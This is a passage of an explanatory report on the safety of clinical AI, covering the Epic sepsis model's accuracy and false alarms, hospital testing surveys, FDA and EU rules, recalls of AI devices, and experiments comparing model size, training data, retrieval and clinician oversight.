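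The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, although few of the excluded patients could have had a useful warning.

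Local tuning may not explain much of the improvement. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The untuned version had an AUC of 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned sites. But the patients and the exact definition of sepsis differed from those at the tuned sites, so a fair test would compare tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

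### Why a better model still raises mostly false alarms

At all four sites, about three quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The reason is that sepsis is uncommon. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease and specificity is the share of healthy patients the model correctly leaves alone.

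Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 950, which is about 142. Only 40 of the 182 alarms, or 22%, are right.

Even if a model caught every case, only 26% of its alarms would be correct, because the 142 false alarms would remain. Raising specificity helps more. Specificity would have to reach almost 96% for half the alarms to be correct at a sensitivity of 80%. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems but a lower share of correct alarms than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

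These figures count each patient once, but staff can receive many alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. At Tufts, about 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4% of individual alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. The AUC at Tufts fell from 0.86 when measured per patient to 0.62 when measured per alert.

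Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms blocked later correct ones for the same patient. A hospital that silences alerts should test the model with the silencing rule in place.

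### A failed test did not remove the old version

Epic replaced its sepsis model with a better one after researchers showed that the original performed poorly, but it is unclear how much this outside scrutiny contributed. Epic began building the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The study's publication did not start that work, but it may have hastened it or influenced the design.

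Many organisations kept using the old version after publication. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new model for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. This continued use is the strongest evidence in the Epic case for the governance explanation, because a better version had been available for three years and evidence against the old one for four.

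The case doesn't show how many patients this harmed. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version affected deaths. Nurses at a hospital with the old model may also spot sepsis without it.

*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026), a position paper, uses the new Epic model to argue that clinical AI fails because of decisions that hospitals leave vague before launch, such as who must respond to an alert and who may overrule it. Without clear answers, staff learn to dismiss alerts or work around them. The argument is plausible, but the paper reinterprets 12 published cases and does not compare hospitals that had made these decisions with hospitals that had not.

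Monitoring a system after launch is also difficult. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which could make a false alarm look correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a miss. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live, which suggests that the alerts did not distort the results much. Tufts avoided such distortion by running the model without showing anyone its scores.

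### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

The best figures on hospital testing come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government report, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Predictive AI here means software that classifies patients or gives them risk scores, as the Epic model does. Of the hospitals that used it:

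| Type of check | Any models (%) | Most or all models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 | 71 |
| Bias | 74 | 57 |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79 | 58 |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked specifically about checks using the hospital's own data. The government report's figures are much higher than those in EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias*, mainly because the two sources define testing differently. EMARKETER cites a study in the journal *Health Affairs* that put the shares at 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. That study analysed the 2023 survey and appears to have counted only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. By that measure, the government report's figures for 2023 are very similar, at 63% and 44%.

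Even the higher figures may be overestimates. Only about half of hospitals responded to the 2024 survey, and they reported on themselves, usually through their chief information officer. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked their models' accuracy. A hospital could also answer yes after a brief check on a few patients, and the published results do not show how many hospitals changed or switched off a model that performed poorly.

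Larger hospitals and those belonging to a chain, which tend to have more money and staff, were also more likely to report local checks. These hospitals probably differ in many other ways that affect patient safety, so if they had fewer AI errors, the checks might not be the reason.

### What the law requires before release

In the United States, the rules for a clinical AI system depend on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version published three weeks earlier. To escape device regulation, software has to meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and CITI Program, a training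 provider, outline:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a clinician's decision rather than driving it.
- It lets the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

A tool that reads the warfarin patient's note and gives her doctor treatment options with reasons could meet all four criteria. If the same tool advised the patient directly, the FDA would apply its device policies, because the exclusion does not cover software for patients or caregivers. Sepsis alarms also remain devices, according to CITI Program.

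The fourth condition relies on the clinician to catch mistakes, but a plan that omits the head scan includes no reasons for the omission. Even when the error is a wrong recommendation, stated reasons may not help much, since physicians in one of the experiments on AI advice often abandoned correct answers when a wrong one came with a supporting citation.

The FDA has recently relaxed parts of its approach. Under its 2022 guidance, software could count as a device because it gave a single recommendation instead of several options. The agency now chooses not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). On January 7, it also withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software,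 according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Covington's lawyers nevertheless conclude that the FDA has kept its overall approach to decision support.

The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA guidance does not directly address medical chatbots or the AI assistants that write clinical notes. FDA guidance is also not binding, so a company's duties depend on the law.

If a product does count as a device, its developer may want to update the model after the FDA has authorised it, but a significant change normally requires a new application. The developer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the developer will test each one and how it will limit the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. This suits a sepsis model that a hospital retunes every year, but it suits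 a general chatbot poorly, because a new base model can change the chatbot's answers on almost any subject.

In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that the law classes as high-risk, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026, which National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

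| Type of high-risk AI | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and education | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* confirms that medical devices belong to the second group. Until then, existing EU medical device law still applies to them, but nobody can yet measure whether the AI Act's extra duties reduce errors.

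### Medical chatbots that anyone can publish

Patients can already use thousands of medical chatbots that no regulator or hospital has tested. OpenAI lets users create custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, with their own instructions and tools, and publish them in its store. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) reports a January 2026 search of the store that found 6,233 GPTs on medical subjects. One account had published 690 of them. About 91% had no user ratings, so patients had little information to help them choose one.

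The researchers then tested 1,500 of these GPTs, including the 1,000 most used. They asked each the same clinical question five times, and a language model scored the answers for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 25% and 30% of the GPTs scored below 0.8. Accuracy barely correlated with the number of conversations or reviews, which suggests that patients cannot use popularity to find the more accurate GPTs.

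A single question is a poor test of a medical adviser, though. A GPT could answer it well and still be dangerous on other subjects, or fail it and still be useful in the narrow specialty it was designed for. The missing correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the average score was 0.92, and when most scores are that high, the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

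OpenAI has rules for GPTs and reviews them, so the study also gives some idea of how well a company enforces its own rules. Automated scoring flagged 54% of the 1,000 most used GPTs as probably breaking OpenAI's policies, compared with 34% of a sample of the least used. These figures depend on a cutoff that the researchers derived from the scores. A firmer result, from a simpler check, is that 57% of the 170 GPTs that could send data to outside services had no accessible privacy policy.

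The audit shows that rules do not guarantee compliance. This is not evidence that better enforcement would make the medical answers more accurate, because a GPT with a perfect privacy policy could still recommend the wrong antibiotic.

### Do untested devices have more recalls?

If testing before release prevents errors, devices released without it should fail more often. Researchers have looked for this pattern in recalls, in which a company corrects or removes a faulty product.

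Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a prospective test on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls.

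About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. These early recalls suggest that some faults were present at launch, when better testing might have found them. After adjustment for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

A newer study found a much weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Before any adjustment, the figures looked much like those of Lee and colleagues:

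| Type of device | Number | Recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6 |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8 |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 7.2 |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1 |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1 |

Hardware made a larger difference to recalls than clinical evidence did. A machine can overheat or have a faulty cable, whatever the accuracy of its AI. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other features, and Lee and colleagues did not. After that adjustment, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

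Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information increased the likelihood of recall. They counted an increase as real if it was at least 80% probable, a lower threshold than most medical studies use. Their data included only 43 recalled devices, so a substantial effect also remains possible.

Recalls are a poor measure of error because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults, and may recall it more often, than one that ignores complaints. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may rush products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also sell more units and be better at detecting faults.

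Better testing of the AI alone would not prevent every recall. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them. A maker would find these problems only by watching clinicians work with the device. Most of the devices in the study were for radiology, so the results may not apply to chatbots that write treatment plans.

### How to test whether governance reduces errors

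The recall studies and hospital surveys show which products and hospitals had more testing, but they do not compare error rates before and after a hospital or regulator required more testing. A recent review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, attributes many failings in hospital governance to shortages of money, time and trained staff, but it also states that the studies it included do not establish that these shortages caused the other problems it identified.

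The results from Penda come closer to showing that governance helps, because errors fell further after its managers began coaching and tracking clinicians. But Penda did not randomly assign any clinics to go without the coaching, and its programme covered how staff used the tool, not whether to buy it or switch it off.

A convincing trial would randomise whole hospitals. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same version of an AI system. All of them eventually adopt a governance programme, but researchers randomly choose which ones start first. The programme requires each hospital to test the system on its own patients, check a sample of its advice every month and switch it off if severe errors exceed a set limit. Researchers then compare hospitals that have started with those still waiting, so that they do not mistake a general improvement over time for an effect of the programme.

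The outcome should be the number of severe errors that reach patients, as counted by physicians who review randomly chosen records without knowing whether the hospital had started the programme. Incident reports would be misleading because they also depend on how many errors the hospital notices. If a hospital made 100 errors and noticed 10 before the programme, then made 60 and noticed 30 afterwards, its reports would triple even though its errors had fallen by 40%.

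Such a trial would need many hospitals, because patients in the same hospital share staff and routines and are therefore not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of records by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of records from each hospital and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. With 200 records per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 5, so 4,000 records from 20 hospitals carry as much information as 800 independent ones. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in severe errors from 10% to 5%, but a fall from 10% to 8% would require about eight times as much information. Adding hospitals would help more than reading extra records from the same ones.

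A second trial could test whether information alone is enough. Half the hospitals would receive monthly reports of the system's errors. The other half would receive the same reports and also have to switch the system off if its errors exceeded the limit. Many organisations kept the old Epic model long after the Michigan study, which is a reason to expect the two groups to differ.

The EU's deadline of August 2, 2028 will allow a test of regulation, though a weaker one than a randomised trial, which researchers can't run on a national law. They could compare the change in error rates at European hospitals with the change at similar hospitals elsewhere that use the same products. They would have to start counting errors well before the deadline, since companies are likely to prepare early, and they would need to separate the law's effect from that of newer models released in the meantime.

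## Which factor matters most when several are varied in one experiment?

Separate studies of model size, training data, system design and oversight cannot show which matters most, because each uses its own cases, models and definition of an error. That requires an experiment that varies several factors on the same questions. Wind and colleagues came closest with their radiology study, in which 34 models each answered the same 200 questions under six deployment conditions. They conclude that the deployment condition affects safety more than the choice of model does, but this conclusion depends heavily on two conditions that no hospital could reproduce.

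### Six ways to ask the same radiology question

The questions were multiple choice and text-only. In one, a newborn has an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel on the chest X-ray, and the correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Before any model ran, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options, marking an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Two of the three wrong answers about the newborn are high-risk because they would lead to different treatment. The third is harmless because it names an overlapping condition that would not change the baby's care.

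All 34 models were open ones released between April 2024 and April 2026, so the study says nothing direct about the leading commercial models. The table shows average results in per cent:

| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | A radiologist's short explanation of the right answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
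| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard RAG | Passages from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Agentic RAG | A report that another system wrote after several searches of Radiopaedia | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Max context | As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

Adding clean evidence made every model more accurate and reduced its high-risk errors. The other additions helped much less. Filling the model's input with retrieved text raised accuracy by half a point but made answers take 50% longer.

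Safety and accuracy mostly moved together, although Wind and colleagues stress that they diverged. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so clean evidence reduced high-risk errors mainly by reducing errors overall. The clearest exception is agentic RAG, which was more accurate than standard RAG but produced slightly more high-risk errors. It also increased dangerous overconfidence in 18 of the 34 models compared with closed-book answers.

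### Why agreement gave little warning

Wind and colleagues calculate their consistency score, which they call confidence, from repeated answers to the same question, usually 20:

confidence = 1 − H / log(k + 1)

Here k is the number of answer options, and the extra 1 allows for invalid replies. H is the entropy of the replies, which is zero if they are all the same and grows as they vary more. On a four-option question, a model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 scores 0.88. If it gives one answer 18 times and another twice, it scores just under 0.80, the cutoff for dangerous overconfidence.

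In the closed-book condition, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With agentic RAG, the averages were even closer, at 96.8% and 93.0%. A hospital that withheld low-confidence answers would therefore still let most of the high-risk errors through.

For the same reason, repeated sampling barely reduced high-risk errors. When eight of the models answered each question up to 20 times and the majority answer counted, the average rate of these errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1% without documents, and from 7.4% to 6.9% with standard RAG.

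Voting between different models was no better. Without documents, a team of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 made high-risk errors on 7.5% of questions, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Across the study's four teams, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions without documents and 6.5% with standard RAG. For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek team, the figure with standard RAG was 9.0%, or 18 questions, which was most of the roughly 26 it got wrong.

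In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of all high-risk errors. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. About two thirds still chose a high-risk option when given clean evidence.

Agentic RAG reduced high-risk errors on some questions and sharply increased them on others. On one question, 82% of models made a high-risk error without documents and 18% did with standard RAG, but every model did with the agentic report. On another, the agentic report cut the share from 62% to zero. The system wrote one report per question and gave it to all 34 models, so one bad report could mislead all of them. A hospital that uses one search system for several models would run the same risk.

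### Does deployment condition really outweigh size?

To compare the factors, Wind and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in results each one explained. They modelled each result as

result = overall average + family effect + condition effect + interaction + remainder

where a family is a series of related models, such as Qwen or Llama. The interaction captures how far a condition helps some families more than others. Each component's share is its sum of squares divided by the total:

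| Source of variation | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment condition | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| Model family | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Interaction | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Remainder | 42 | 43 | 37 |

The 9% share for model family does not measure the effect of size. The Qwen family alone ranges from 0.5 billion to 235 billion parameters, and differences between its members are counted in the remainder, which is almost as large as the share for deployment condition. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not isolate size.

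The share for deployment condition also depends on clean and conflict evidence, which was written by someone who knew the right answers. For example, one question asks which statement about treating narrowed leg arteries reflects current guidelines. The right option says that patients should take two antiplatelet drugs after receiving a stent, and the clean evidence says that guidelines recommend this. A model can answer by matching the two sentences. Wind and colleagues describe clean evidence as an upper bound, not something a hospital could deploy, but they still include it when calculating the share.

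Without those two conditions, average accuracy varies by only 4.6 points, from 73.5% to 78.1%. Average closed-book accuracy varies by about 18 points between model families.

In a rough recalculation from the published averages, deployment condition's share of the variation falls from 43% across all six conditions to about 2% or 3% across the four realistic ones. For high-risk errors, it falls from 45% to between 3% and 5%. The squared distances of the six condition averages from their mean add up to about 442. If that is 43% of the variation, the total is about 1,030, which leaves about 590 for everything else. For the four realistic conditions alone, the squared distances add up to only 13. Those four conditions must contain at least two thirds of the 590, because the models differed less in the remaining two, where they had the answer in front of them.

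This does not prove that size matters more, because a factor's share of the variation depends on which versions of it the researchers include. Including very small models, which few hospitals would choose for this work, inflates the variation between models, just as including clean evidence inflates the variation between conditions.

A factor that explains little of the overall variation can also have a large effect in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of AI safety tests outside medicine, found that the scaffold (the software that guides a model through a task) explained 0.5% of the variation in results. But for one model on one test, changing the scaffold moved the safety score by up to 47.5 points.

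It is more informative to ask how many errors a particular change prevents. Three Qwen3 models from the same release allow this, because Wind and colleagues list their separate results. The table shows high-risk errors in per cent:

| Model | Closed-book | Standard RAG | Conflict evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

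Replacing the smallest model with the largest prevented 5.5 high-risk errors per 100 questions. Giving the smallest model retrieved documents prevented 4.5, and doing both prevented 8. With only 200 questions, the difference between 5.5 and 4.5 could easily be chance. But the results suggest that size and retrieval both help, and that using both helps more than using either alone.

Other features of the test limit what it can show about patient care. The models had to reply with a single letter, and those not designed for reasoning could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to work through a problem. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model would leave out an action the patient needs, which was the most common kind of severe error in NOHARM.

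The danger labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist independently labelled 69% of the options high-risk, compared with the first radiologist's 33%. The two agreed on only 60% of options, so the true rate of dangerous errors could be considerably higher than the rate in the table.

### Was the orthopaedic comparison fair?

In *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that specialised design matters more than size. They built IndicBERT-HPA, a small classifier that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal, hip and unknown. They compared it with three general language models, including Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B.

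On a test with equal numbers of notes in each category, the classifier labeled 92% of the notes correctly. The language models averaged between 20% and 26%, barely better than the 17% expected from guessing. When the categories appeared in their natural proportions, the classifier scored 86% and the language models between 50% and 62%.

The classifier had trained on thousands of labelled notes from the same collection, whereas the language models had no training on the task. That matters because the categories overlap. A hip fracture could reasonably be labelled a hip, bone or musculoskeletal problem, and a model can learn which label the hospital's doctors prefer only from examples. The language models were also small and old by current standards.

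The comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between a chatbot that has not been fine-tuned and a classifier trained on the hospital's own notes. But the systems also differed in training, so it does not fairly test whether specialised design beats size. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not apply to fine-tuned language models, yet they conclude that scale cannot replace a design suited to the task.

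The paper also reports two figures that can hardly both be true. On the balanced test, plain IndicBERT put 70% of Punjabi notes in the right category but had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Ali and colleagues also describe the language models' calibration as unstable, but their results tables give calibration figures only for the classifiers.

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. The task was to find medical terms in Japanese case reports and sort them into 113 categories. After training, two classifiers based on BERT, an older and smaller kind of model, had F1 scores of about 0.84. The best of nine language models scored 0.34 without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same 1,672 sentences, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.88 and 0.91, higher than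 both classifiers. The smallest, with 1.8 billion, scored 0.83.

Even this result depended on the models' output limit. A language model has to write out every term it finds, and Han and colleagues at first limited its output to 900 tokens, which cut some lists short. Raising the limit improved scores by 0.05 to 0.09. At the lower limit, at least one of the eight larger models would have scored below both classifiers.

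Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*, varied size and training data together. Their models read what doctors knew when a patient arrived at hospital and predicted the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. One version of each model had no extra training, a second learned from past cases with the correct codes, and a third also learned from written reasoning about those cases. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged so that rare codes count as much as common ones:

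| Model | No extra training | Codes only | Codes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.2 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

Both size and training helped. The 8-billion-parameter model with full training scored about the same as an untrained model four times its size (13.1). A classifier with only 150 million parameters scored 8.2 and beat an untrained medical model with 27 billion, much as in the orthopaedic study. But the smallest Qwen3 model, when also fully trained, beat that classifier.

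Training on codes alone improved the 32-billion-parameter model's coding, but the share of cases in which it ranked the right diagnosis first fell from 50.5% to 27.9%. A ranking of factors based on one measure could therefore be wrong for another.

### An experiment that crosses all four factors

None of these experiments tested whether a human reviewer would have caught the errors. A decisive one would vary all four factors on the same patients and count severe errors in written care plans. Two versions of each factor give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations:

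| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion, from the same series and release |
| Data | General model as released | The same model fine-tuned on clinician-checked plans for other patients |
| System design | Patient's notes only | Notes plus retrieved documents and a drug-interaction checker |
| Oversight | No review | A doctor reviews the plan for up to ten minutes |

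Researchers could take 400 recent cases from several hospitals, including some with missing test results or an important detail buried in the notes. Before any model ran, specialists would list the actions each patient needed and the ones that would cause harm. The people who built the search system or reviewed the plans would not see these lists. Scorers would not know which combination had produced each plan, and they would count needed actions left out separately from harmful actions included.

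Clinician-written evidence could still be used. A specialist who had seen the patient's notes but not the list of correct actions could write a short briefing for the model. That would show, without giving away the answer, how much a very good search system might achieve.

The same fine-tuning settings can affect small and large models differently. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found that identical LoRA settings trained a different number of parameters in each size of model. Researchers should therefore choose the best settings for each size, using cases that are not in the final test. They should also train a comparison version on the same number of non-medical examples, to separate the effect of medical content from that of extra training.

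Half of the combinations include a doctor, so 400 cases would require 3,200 reviews. If 80 doctors reviewed 40 plans each, each would spend just under seven hours on the work. No doctor should see the same case twice, because they would remember it. Each doctor should also write some plans without AI, to show whether a reviewed plan is better than one the doctor would have written alone.

The wording of the instructions and random variation between runs can also affect the results. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more wordings and runs reduces this noise but cannot remove the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. Researchers should therefore score the plans in at least two ways and check whether the factors rank in the same order.

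Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Models are too small | The larger model makes far fewer severe errors in every set-up |
| Medical data is too scarce or poor | Medical fine-tuning cuts severe errors at both sizes, and non-medical training does not |
| Systems are badly designed | The same model makes far fewer severe errors with documents and tools |
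| Oversight is too weak | Review removes most severe errors, whichever model wrote the plan |

More than one prediction could be correct, so the combinations matter as much as the separate effects. Suppose the small general model makes 24 severe errors per 100 cases on its own, and either a larger model or retrieved documents would halve this to 12. If both together still leave 11 errors, the two changes mostly fix the same mistakes, perhaps because the larger model can already supply the facts the search would find. A hospital could then choose the cheaper one. If both together leave only 6, they fix different mistakes, and the hospital has good reason to pay for both.

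It is harder to detect that one factor's effect depends on another than to detect the effect of a single factor. If about 20% of plans contained a severe error, 400 cases would be roughly enough to detect a three-point change from one factor. With the same number of cases, a factor's effect would have to differ by about six points depending on the other factor for the difference to be detectable.

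The effect of a doctor's review is especially likely to depend on the other factors, because a doctor who improves a weak system's plans can make a strong system's plans worse. The average effect across both systems could be close to zero even if review had a large effect on each.
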